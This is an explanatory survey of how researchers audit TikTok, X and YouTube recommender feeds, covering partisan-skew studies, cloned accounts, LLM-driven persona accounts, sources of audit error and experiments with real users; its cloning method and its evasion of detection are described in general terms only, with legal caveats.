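Accounts for two political parties are easier to match than accounts for cooking and vaccination. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues tried to make Democratic and Republican accounts as alike as possible in everything but party.

Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers opened 21 accounts on 21 phones, which they made appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They gave every account an age between 22 and 24. They trained nine accounts on Democratic videos and nine on Republican ones, playing up to 400 videos on each account for a minute each. The remaining three accounts, all with their location set to Georgia, had no training. For the rest of the week, the accounts scrolled through the For You page, playing ten videos an hour for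 up to ten seconds each.

To balance the training, the team found 54 partisan channels and paired channels from opposite parties that had similar numbers of followers and likes. It used the ten closest pairs and added two more when channels disappeared during the study.

*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, describes resetting every phone each week and losing weeks of Texas data when the connection failed. TikTok also suspended some accounts. The researchers kept 323 of 567 runs. They lowered the minimum from a planned 500 videos per run to 150 because the accounts watched fewer than expected.

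The accounts recorded 284,093 recommendations, about a quarter of which had usable English transcripts. Three language models classified each transcript. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more favouring the other side. The paper's other figures suggest that these are percentage points. Most of the difference in videos favouring the other side came from attacks on the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos reached Democratic accounts at a rate of 14.2%, while anti-Republican videos reached Republican accounts at 5.8%. Praise for the opposing party was about equally rare for both groups.

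#### Testing rival explanations

A recommender that treated both parties alike could still produce this skew if Republican videos were more popular. To test this, the researchers built 48 simple substitutes for TikTok's recommender. Each picked videos at random, weighted by a public measure such as likes, shares or followers, or by a combination of them. Some also favoured recent videos. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the results in more detail. In the real feeds, the share of Republican-aligned videos exceeded the share of Democratic-aligned ones by about 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. All 48 substitutes fell well short of that, and most leaned Democratic.

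The researchers used a sample of comments to check whether Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would give TikTok a reason to show Democrats more videos from the other party. They found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Of the comments on Democratic videos, 12.9% took the Republican side, while 8.5% of those on Republican videos took the Democratic side, a difference that could be due to chance. The skew also persisted in a regression that controlled for state, week, amount of training and the popularity of the videos.

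TikTok has information that outsiders lack, above all how long people watch each video. The researchers therefore calculated how strong a hidden signal would have to be to explain the skew. Republican videos led on a combined measure of comments, likes, plays and shares, but that lead would have to be 9.4 times as large to account for the skew.

These tests make popularity a poor explanation, but they do less to rule out watch time. The factor of 9.4 compares a hidden signal with public ones, and nobody outside TikTok knows whether the parties' gap in watch time is similar. An infuriating video can hold someone's attention without earning a like. TikTok relies on time spent, so watch time, which the researchers couldn't observe, may be the most important signal. If watch time did explain the skew, the recommender would still be responsible, and the finding would point to its objective as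 the part to change.

The training videos are another possible explanation. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have inferred that one group of accounts liked politicians and the other liked commentators, who perhaps attack their opponents more often. The training videos for Republican accounts also contained somewhat more attacks than praise, though this imbalance did not predict how many attacks an account later received.

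The team made more cautious claims about cause in the later version. In 2025 it wrote of a Republican bias in TikTok's algorithm and argued that a sufficiently strong hidden signal was unlikely to exist. In the Nature paper, it concludes that the data cannot determine whether the mechanism is "algorithmic rules, content supply or other factors". The later wording is better supported, because the study shows that TikTok's feed responded differently to two similar kinds of account and makes one simple explanation unlikely, but does not identify the cause.

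About a year later, Pecher and colleagues found a drift in the opposite direction, which is another reason for caution. They used the website instead of phones, and their accounts liked videos as well as watching them, so the methods may account for the difference. They suggest that events in the United States may also have contributed. Either way, the 2024 skew on its own is weak evidence of a fixed partisan bias in TikTok's scoring rule.

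### Cloned accounts

Matching accounts by hand always leaves some difference. Even if two accounts follow the same script, TikTok serves them different videos, so their histories soon diverge. Kaplan and colleagues solved this by copying one account's viewing history into several new ones, a method they call cloning. The clones start with the same record of watched and skipped videos, so the auditor can then make them act differently and measure what follows.

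#### How cloning works

The TikTok app continually sends the company's servers reports of which videos appeared on screen and how long each one played. The researchers ran the app on simulated Android phones, intercepted these reports, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok. The servers then recorded the new account as having played videos that it had never played.

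This took considerable reverse engineering because the app encrypts its traffic, packs the reports in its own formats and attaches to each request a code that TikTok's servers check. The researchers made a running copy of the app produce the code instead of working out how to produce it themselves.

The researchers first checked that the clones behaved like the original account. They trained one account on cooking, cloned it four times and opened three fresh accounts for comparison. Scrolling through the feeds would have changed them, so the researchers found a way to request the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any views. The four clones got about as many cooking videos as the original and considerably more than the fresh accounts.

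Accounts with similar totals can still have different feeds, because TikTok's recommendations include some randomness. Cloning also can't copy searches, so a clone can respond differently from the account it came from. This doesn't affect comparisons between clones, because they all lack the same searches.

#### Skipping and "Not Interested"

The main experiment tested whether people can remove a topic they no longer want from their feed. It covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. In each run, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on the topic. By the end, the topic made up 38% to 44.5% of the feed.

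The researchers then made four clones. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested", an option available only in the share menu or by pressing and holding the video. After another 200 videos, one clone from each pair went back to watching the topic while its partner carried on as before. They counted a relapse if the clone that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than its partner.

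In a preliminary test on cooking, clones that kept watching the topic got 30.5% cooking videos. Clones that skipped everything got 16%, and clones that used "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an untrained account. The 15 main runs were less consistent:

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
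|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore has an effect, though some users don't believe it does. But the effect is not permanent. In a third of the runs, the topic returned once the account started watching it again. That partly supports the European Commission's view that the button stops working after a while, although these accounts had changed their behaviour. The researchers note that an effect can be statistically clear and still fall short of what users expect.

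The clones shared a history and drew on the same supply of videos at the same time, so neither history nor supply can explain the differences between them. This is a big advantage over the election audit. But the clones that used "Not Interested" first watched the video, while the others skipped it, so the groups differed in watching as well as in clicking. Watching a video normally leads the feed to show more like it, so the button alone probably has a stronger effect than these results suggest. Each clone also repeated its behaviour over 200 videos, so the results include how the feed adapted along the way and don't isolate the effect of a single click.

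The significance tests probably also produce too many false positives, because they treat each video as an independent draw. A safer benchmark would be the difference between two clones that behave identically. If such clones often differ by ten cooking videos, a gap of ten between clones that behave differently is weak evidence that their behavior changed the feed.

Cloning shows how a user's behaviour changes the feed, but not which part of the recommender produces the change. "Not Interested" could work through a negative scoring weight, a lower prediction of how long the person will watch, or a filter that removes similar videos after scoring. Each would reduce the number of cooking videos. An auditor could get closer to the cause by changing a setting in one clone instead of an action. Turning off profiling in one of two clones would show how much personalisation contributes to the harm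 for that history. Giving two clones different registered ages would show whether the app protects a 14-year-old who has watched the same stunt clips as an adult.

### Accounts run by language models

Most sock puppet accounts follow fixed rules, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag. Cao and Shen argue in *AuditAgent* that such scripts cannot adapt when an app's layout changes and that they behave very differently from real users. Auditors can instead give a language model a persona and have it predict how that person would react to each post.

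*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, by Morosini, Cen and colleagues, describes the first large audit of this kind on a live platform. The team ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. It wrote 14 personas, using census data and a survey-based classification of American political types, and assigned each to 80 accounts. GPT-4o was given the account's persona with every post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but the accounts did not write posts themselves.

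The personas allow the auditor to separate who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. Among real people the two go together. If 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds get different feeds, X may be responding to their ages or to the different things they like. Morosini and colleagues define the effect they want as

Δ = E[Y | signal s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | signal s₀, behaviour π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are two versions of a profile detail such as age, π is the persona's rule for reacting to posts, and E is the average over accounts. Because π is the same in both terms, any difference between them comes from how X responds to the profile, including effects that build up as the account reacts to the posts it gets.

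Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty kept the original profile, 20 had a different birth date, 20 had a display name that suggested another gender, and 20 had an IP address in another place.

Averaged over all the personas, these changes made little difference. Two of the 18 effects were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also showed that the profile changes had some effect on all six outcomes. X therefore seems to respond to profile details, but in different directions for different kinds of user. Because each group had only 20 accounts, the researchers treat the individual effects as exploratory.

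A missing effect is hard to interpret here. X asks for a birth date but would have to infer gender from a display name. If it didn't infer gender, changing the name made no difference to the recommender, and the renamed accounts would get feeds similar to the originals' even if X treated men and women very differently.

#### Comparing X's two feeds

The same accounts were also used to compare X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. The table shows how much larger or smaller each kind of post's share was in For You than in Following.

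| Posts | Share of the Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

An asterisk marks a figure that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large relative increase in toxic posts looks smaller in absolute terms, from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%.

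The row for right-leaning posts is the most useful for finding the cause. Their share rose by about the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which counts against the idea that X was only giving people what they liked. But the For You feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, and many popular posts probably leaned right in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. The increase could therefore have come from the supply of posts. It could also have come from a scoring rule that rewards the kind of engagement those posts attracted, or from a model that overestimated that engagement.

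Morosini and colleagues argue that audits of behaviour remain necessary because harmful patterns often emerge from the optimisation objective and can't be read from the code. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they recorded every For You feed under whatever objective X was using at the time.

A language model doesn't react to posts as a real person would, and the instructions required the agents to engage with at least one post in every five. This matters less for the profile experiment than for the comparison of feeds. If GPT-4o likes posts too often, it does so in both profile groups, and a constant bias cancels when the auditor subtracts one group from the other. In the comparison of feeds, the model's habits can affect how much X personalises the For You feed, and so change the size of the effect.

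### Access and legal limits

None of these audits needed the platform's permission or data, but they did need equipment and ways to avoid detection. The Nature team avoided commercial VPN services, whose addresses TikTok might recognise, and Morosini and colleagues added human-like delays and opened their accounts gradually. A platform can still end an audit by improving its detection. TikTok increased its detection efforts after 11 November 2024, which prevented Ibrahim and colleagues from learning whether the skew outlasted the election.

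Platforms' terms of service often prohibit automated access. The Nature paper argues that such terms do not necessarily rule out collecting public data for research in the public interest. In the American case Sandvig v. Barr, the court found that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal law against hacking. Morosini and colleagues, who consulted a law clinic, cite the case more broadly, as allowing researchers to break a platform's terms. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

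Cloning carries more legal risk than scrolling, because it involves bypassing the app's encryption and sending the company false viewing reports. In the EU, the DSA's right of access to public data may not protect a sock-puppet audit, because a feed personalised for a fake teenager's account is not clearly public.

Automated accounts can also affect other people. A like from a bot adds to a post's count and may lead the recommender to promote it. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues kept their accounts from liking videos, commenting or following anyone. An auditor studying self-harm videos has a strong reason to do the same, even though it makes the accounts less realistic.

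A regulator could learn much more from the same accounts by telling the platform, after the test, which accounts were its own and asking for the internal records of each feed they received: the shortlist, the predictions, the weights and any posts removed by filters. If the accounts that watched stunt clips got more of them, the regulator could check whether the clips were already common on the shortlist, whether the model predicted long viewing times for them, or whether a large weight pushed them up. The request would be narrow, and it would raise few privacy problems because the accounts belong to no real person. The regulator would have to order the platform to keep the records without revealing in advance which accounts were tests, because the platform could otherwise treat them differently.

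## Errors that the audit itself introduces

An auditor can blame the recommender for something the test accounts caused, even with complete records of what the platform served to those accounts. One way to measure such errors is to audit a feed whose workings the auditor already knows.

### Audits of a simulated Twitter

*Auditing the audits* built a feed of this kind. It collected 16.7 million views of posts from volunteers who had installed a browser extension, and trained a model to predict which posts a given person would like or retweet. It then simulated two feeds for 6,363 real accounts over 15 days in March 2023, one showing the newest posts first and the other ranking posts by the probability of a like plus the probability of a retweet. Because this ranking rule never changed, any disagreement between two audits of the simulated platform must come from how the auditor set them up.

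The number of accounts that a test account follows makes a large difference:

| Test accounts | Median age of posts, newest-first feed | Median age of posts, ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 others | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours | 1.7 |
| Follow a realistic spread | 47 minutes | 4.52 hours | 5.8 |

Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the test accounts in one earlier audit followed only 55 to 59. An account that follows few others soon runs out of recent posts, so even its newest-first feed contains fairly old ones. An audit with such accounts would greatly understate how much ranking increases the age of the posts shown. The researchers are inconsistent about this effect, writing in one place that following few accounts may exaggerate the difference between the ranked and newest-first feeds and in another that it reduces the difference.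 Their figures support the second statement, both for the age of posts and for the variety of authors.

Short sessions cause the opposite error, making ranking appear to reduce the variety of authors more than it does. The researchers measured variety by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally frequent authors that would give the same variety. Ranking reduced it by 40% in the first 10 posts, but by 30% when session lengths were taken from the volunteers' records, where the median was 30 posts. An audit whose accounts follow too few people and read too few posts could therefore produce a plausible figure because the two errors partly cancel.

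When the researchers split users by leaning, the simulation's apparent right-wing bias turned out to be mostly a preference for each user's own side. Far-left users, however, saw up to 102% more posts from some far-right members of the French parliament in the ranked feed. The researchers explained this by a second political dimension, hostility to elites, which those users and politicians share. An auditor with only a left-right scale might have reported that the algorithm pushes the far left towards the far right.

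The simulated feeds contained no posts from strangers, and the model did not learn from its own recommendations, so an auditor can't use these percentages to correct an audit of X. It is better to repeat part of the audit with different numbers of followed accounts and different session lengths, and see whether the finding still holds.

### Accounts that follow every recommendation

Many audits of video platforms use accounts that play whatever the recommender suggests. Suppose three of 20 suggested videos promote a conspiracy theory. An account that picks at random plays one of them 15% of the time. If a viewer is a tenth as likely to choose each of these three videos as each of the others, the viewer plays one of them 1.7% of the time. After 20 such choices, the account will have watched about three and the viewer probably none. The recommender then responds to two different histories,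 and the gap between the feeds grows.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small model to show that choosing videos at random could explain why audits find recommenders promoting extreme videos that real users seldom watch. The model has 600 videos on five political topics, and its recommender suggests videos that similar users have watched. When new users started with one far-right video and then chose at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose in 20 steps from about 13%, close to the 12.5% far-right share of the catalogue, to about 17%.

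The researchers then let users choose by their own tastes. They counted a topic as amplified for a user only if the user watched more of it than they would have picked from the whole catalogue. By that definition, the recommender never amplified the far left or the far right. The recommender and the catalogue were the same in both tests, so the drift in the first test came from how the accounts chose.

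The researchers compare their result to an existence proof. It shows that blind following can create the paradox, but not that it does so on YouTube. They also tried only one set of parameters. They note that the drift depends only on how niche a topic is, not on how extreme, so the same thing could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. An auditor who finds a drift towards extreme videos should therefore run the same test on a harmless niche topic. If the accounts in that test drift just as far, the recommender does not promote extreme videos in particular, although the drift may still expose people to harm.

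#### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, ran a similar comparison on YouTube itself. They selected 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of American desktop users. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the real user's remaining 60 videos. The other three each followed a simple rule, playing either the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random sidebar suggestion or a random homepage suggestion.

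The researchers calculated

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule led to

A negative value would mean that the recommender led to more partisan videos than the person's own choices did. On average, the value was positive for all three rules and largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. If anything, the recommender made what they watched less partisan. An automated account's feed can therefore become more partisan over time, as some feeds did in the 2023 YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues, and still be milder than what a matching viewer would have chosen.

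An audit's result can also depend on which part of the site the auditor records. When YouTube accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. An auditor who recorded only the sidebar would conclude that earlier viewing soon stops affecting recommendations, but might conclude otherwise from the homepage alone.

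This design is much better than blind following, but it measures preference imperfectly. The real people had probably found some of their 120 videos through recommendations, and years of using YouTube may have influenced their tastes. The comparison can therefore show what happens when someone lets the recommender make every choice for 60 videos, but not what they would have watched if the recommender had never existed. The accounts also played videos for half the time that the real viewers did, and the researchers scored partisanship by channel, not by video. Their results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend borderline videos less often.

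### Averages and the vulnerable few

An average over real users can also hide severe harm to a few of them. Suppose a video app introduces a new recommender for 1,000 teenagers. For 990 of them, the share of diet videos in the feed falls from 4% to 3%. For the other ten, who have a history of eating disorders, it rises from 10% to 60%. The average share falls from 4.06% to 3.57%, and the company can truthfully report that the typical teenager sees fewer diet videos.

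Exposure to harmful material is often concentrated among a few users. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, cites a finding that 1% of Twitter users consumed 80% of the fake news on the site during the 2016 US election. A random sample of 200 users would contain about two of these users.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues anticipated this problem. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of their sample, so they chose 93 of their 125 histories from that group. Since the moderating effect was strongest in that group, the objection does little to weaken their conclusion about partisan news. But the group with the heaviest far-right viewing contained 17 histories, and adults who watch political videos on a desktop computer poorly represent a 14-year-old with an eating disorder.

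Horta Ribeiro and colleagues define amplification by comparing the feed with people's own preferences, so a recommender that gives a depressed teenager as many self-harm videos as the teenager would choose has amplified nothing. This definition sensibly separates the recommender's contribution from user demand, but it doesn't settle whether the platform should meet that demand. The DSA covers risks from the way people use a service as well as from its design. An auditor should therefore recruit enough people from the group at risk and report the worst feeds separately from the average.

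### How small choices change the result

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran pairs of simultaneous audits that differed in one choice. They gave each account 32 training videos and a final "seed" video, then followed its recommendations for ten steps.

| Choice | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Niche or mainstream seed video | Large, and bigger than the effect of the training videos |
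| Niche or mainstream training videos | Changed how popular the recommended videos were |
| Recording the first step or the tenth | Average views fell from 13.7 million to 6.0 million |
| Watching 10%, 25%, 50% or all of each video | No significant difference |
| Logging in or only keeping cookies | No significant difference |
| Clicking a link or loading its address | No significant difference |

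Depth helps explain why earlier audits of YouTube contradict each other. An auditor who stops after one step may report that the site favours popular videos, while one who takes ten may report that it leads people to obscure ones. A single seed video can also outweigh 32 training videos, so an auditor who uses the same seed for every account may mostly be measuring the response to that video.

The last three rows would save auditors a lot of money, but the evidence for them is weaker. Chandio and colleagues had only four sets of recommendations for each version of a choice. For watching 50% of a video instead of 25%, the uncertainty interval for the effect on popularity ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the effect could be large. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that YouTube treats logged-out browsers differently from logged-in accounts.

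Chandio and colleagues' method of comparison is probably more useful than any single result. They measured how much identically configured accounts differed from each other and how much accounts with different configurations differed. They counted only the amount by which the second difference exceeded the first as an effect. Auditors of any platform can use this check, which requires only some duplicate accounts.

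### Repeating audits of TikTok

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier studies of what personalises the For You feed. The work took about nine person-months. The published code for one study lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code was broken. Some older methods had also given TikTok the wrong signal, for example by playing videos on the chosen interest for less time than other videos.

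The results had also changed. The earlier studies found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in January and February 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest influence. TikTok may have altered its recommender, but its videos had changed too, and the new audit corrected some of the old methods. Without an archive of the videos that the original accounts received, nobody can separate these explanations. A regulator has the same problem when it compares a new audit with one from three years earlier to check whether a platform has fixed its feed.

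Feeds differed greatly between accounts by chance. Mosnar and colleagues measured the similarity of two videos as the number of hashtags they share divided by the number of distinct hashtags across both. By this measure, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in one of the original studies. An auditor who compared one account that likes videos with one that doesn't could easily mistake this variation for an effect of liking.

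The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. One measure assumes that personalised feeds contain less popular videos, so a larger fall in popularity means more personalisation. On this measure, accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer seemed less personalised than their comparison accounts, because popularity fell by 2% in their feeds and by 38% in the comparison feeds. A measure based on hashtags suggested the opposite, that watching was the strongest influence on personalisation. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could publish either conclusion, so it is important to choose one in advance and report how a second compares.

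#### Actions that never registered

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records on their own accounts. The viewing histories matched the audit's records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The researchers found the same gap for ordinary accounts that used only the website, whereas actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

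The weak effect of liking may therefore mean only that TikTok's recommender never received the likes. Other audits that rely on the website could have the same fault, including the comparison of cooking and polarising topics by Pecher and colleagues. Their accounts also watched the matching videos to the end, however, which gave the recommender another signal to adapt to. An auditor can check for missing actions by making the same data request, ideally between a short pilot and the main audit.

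### Labelling errors

Auditors usually rely on a classifier to count harmful videos, and its mistakes can hide a difference between two feeds or create one. Let p be the true share of videos on a topic, r the proportion of those videos that the classifier catches, and f the proportion of other videos that it wrongly includes. The measured share is

m = r p + f (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier catches a share r of the cooking videos in a feed and wrongly labels a share f of the other videos as cooking. If r and f are the same for two feeds, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (r − f). Kaplan and colleagues found that ChatGPT caught 79% of the cooking videos in their test. With an assumed f of 1%, feeds that really contain 40% and 10% cooking videos would appear to contain 32.2% and 8.8%. The measured gap would be 23.4 points instead of 30, so the audit would understate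 the effect.

The error is more dangerous when r, the share of stunt clips that the classifier catches, differs between the feeds. Suppose stunt clips make up 10% of both teenagers' and adults' feeds. If the classifier catches 90% of the clips in the teenagers' feeds but only 60% in the adults', and raises no false alarms, the measured shares are 9% and 6%. The platform then appears to show teenagers a 50% larger share of stunt clips than adults. To rule this out, the auditor has to hand-label a sample from each feed that includes videos the classifier rejected, and estimate r and the false-alarm rate f separately for each group.

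Sometimes people cannot label the videos reliably either. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) compared advertising in the feeds of simulated minors and adults on TikTok. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's label for the type of advertisement in 88.5% and 90.3% of cases. But the accounts simulating an interest in politics had received so much AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that both the model and the checkers had trouble labelling the videos, so the researchers dropped the topic. That left six accounts, two for each remaining interest.

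When a classifier also decides what the audit accounts watch, its errors can change the feed. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched only videos that ChatGPT had labelled as on topic. Whenever ChatGPT missed a cooking video, the account skipped it, which TikTok could treat as a lack of interest. Correcting the final count with the formula can't undo this effect, because the feed has already adapted to the mistake.

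### Volunteers who are not typical

Records from real people avoid artificial behaviour, but people choose whether to hand them over. *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data* (Keusch, 2024) studied more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of them managed to. *The blind spot in data donations* (2024), a Dutch study, found that age and digital skill affected who donated, while concern about privacy did not.

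The politics of data donors vary between studies, so auditors can't apply a standard correction for them. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, summarises a study by Ernesto de León in which 500 of the roughly 4,600 invited members of a representative Dutch sample donated. The donors were older, better educated and less left-leaning than the rest. But *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* cites a study in which left-leaning people were more likely to donate.

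De León also found that relationships between people's characteristics and their online habits were mostly similar among donors and in the full sample, though a few changed direction. This suggests that donated data are safer for comparing groups than for estimating how common a harm is. Few studies have tested whether donors differ in what the researchers want to measure, and this could matter a great deal for harmful feeds. If 5% of teenagers have feeds full of self-harm videos, and they are a fifth as likely as others to donate, they will make up only about 1% of donors. An auditor can check for this bias by asking everyone invited a few questions about what they see, then comparing donors' answers with non-donors'.

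Donated records can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) points out that posts may have disappeared by the time researchers try to collect them. Since platforms delete many of the worst posts, collecting posts late will probably make a feed look safer than it was. Saving each post when it appears on screen prevents this.

An audit that relies on click logs can overestimate the recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Many such shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, someone who clicks on a recommended diet video might have watched one anyway.

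### Platforms that recognise the audit

TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. They suspect the bans were caused by their proxy servers, which made accounts appear to be in a chosen country, because some of the servers were in a different country. A proxy in the wrong country can also cause an account to receive the wrong country's videos.

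Bans can bias a comparison if they affect one group more than another. TikTok flagged the account set in Germany before it could finish its four sessions. Its feed looked the most like the American ones, but perhaps only because it was shorter, since the feeds of identical accounts grew less alike over time. An auditor should compare accounts over the same number of videos and report how many accounts each group lost.

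A platform could also leave accounts it suspects are automated running but treat them differently. Auditors can look for this by having a few people follow the same script by hand on phones. If these people's feeds differ from the automated accounts' feeds more than they differ from each other, the platform may be reacting to the automation.

Deliberate evasion is harder to detect. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that a platform that knows which models the auditor would find believable can always appear both fair and honest, as long as one of those models passes the fairness test. The platform can present that model to the auditor, though on a feed this works only if it can show auditors something different from what its users get. The proof supports the European Commission's secrecy about its tests, but the Commission could let outsiders look for errors by publishing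 its methods after an investigation and using new ones next time.

Even a platform that can't identify the auditor's accounts can game a known measure. If an audit counts videos with certain diet hashtags, the recommender can switch to equally harmful videos without them, which improves the score without reducing the harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) proposes that auditors publish groups of equivalent items and give every item the highest harm score in its group, so that swapping one for another doesn't improve the score. So far the method has passed only synthetic tests, and it depends on the auditor anticipating the substitutes.

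### Checks before blaming the platform

1. Run several identical accounts in each group. If they differ from each other as much as the groups do, there is no finding yet.
2. Vary the number of accounts followed, the session length and the last video before recording. Discard a result that appears under only one setting, unless that setting matches the people at risk.
3. Replace blind following with real viewing histories, or with several plausible patterns of choice.
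4. Fix the main measure in advance, report a second one, and show the worst feeds as well as the average.
5. Hand-label a random sample from each group's feed and compare the classifier's error rates.
6. Compare the platform's record of each account with the auditor's own log, and check whether bans or missing actions affected one group more.
7. For donated data, compare donors with the people who declined, using a question about the harm itself.
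8. Repeat the audit with the same code after a few weeks, and keep every recommended video from both rounds.

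## Experiments and data donation with real users

Auditors can avoid the artificial behaviour of automated accounts by studying real users, who either hand over records of their feeds (data donation) or agree to take part in an experiment. Researchers have mainly used three designs.

| Design | What researchers compare | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds | Two feeds drawn for the same person at the same time | Volunteers with a browser extension, and a platform that offers both feeds |
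| Random assignment | Groups of people whom chance has put on different feeds | The company's help, a feed setting that users can change themselves, or a platform that lets outsiders build feeds |
| Live re-ranking | The platform's own feed and a version that an extension reorders before it appears | Volunteers with an extension, and a server that scores posts within seconds |

Paired feeds remove differences between people but, unlike the other designs, can't show how a feed changes people over time. Extensions work in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, which seriously limits their use for studying TikTok or teenagers. The experiments below mostly concern American adults and politics, so an auditor of self-harm videos can use their methods but not their results.

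### What people click and what they say they want

A revealed preference is inferred from what people do, and a stated preference is what people report when asked. An engagement objective relies on revealed preferences, since it treats a reply or a long look as a sign that someone wants more of the same. If people say they don't want the posts they react to, engagement is a poor proxy for what they value.

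Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each of 806 volunteers' ranked feeds, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each volunteer followed. Each volunteer then rated the posts from both sets in random order.

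Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the chronological posts varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 each. After reading them, readers felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and felt angrier but also slightly happier. Overall, readers wanted to see the ranked posts marginally more than the chronological ones (0.06), but wanted the ranked feed's political posts less (0.18).

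The last result weakens the defence that the recommender merely found people the angrier politics they wanted. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on politics their behaviour did not match their answers.

#### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each volunteer from the roughly 20 posts the person had rated. They scored each post 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see posts like it, and kept the top ten. These feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

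However, almost all of the reduction came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference may therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. It also reflects the wishes of the viewer, not those of the people under attack, so it would be a weak remedy for abuse of a minority when some viewers enjoy that abuse. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without any increase in posts from the reader's own side.

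The pool of posts was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if a feed offered any. Rating posts one at a time may also miss what people want from a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) considered the balance and diversity of views across an entire feed, and what other people should see.

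This test comes closer to isolating the objective than a comparison with a chronological feed does, because it reorders posts from a fixed pool. But Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, while the new ranking used each person's actual answers, so the test changes both the objective and the use of predictions. A cleaner test would rank the same 20 posts by the actions each person took. Any difference between that feed and the stated-preference feed would then come from the choice of target, since neither would depend on predictions.

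A later experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let participants choose which values their feeds should promote. The resulting rankings were uncorrelated with the engagement rankings. This is evidence that an engagement ranking carries little information about the values people choose, but not that it works against those values.

#### Why right-leaning accounts gained

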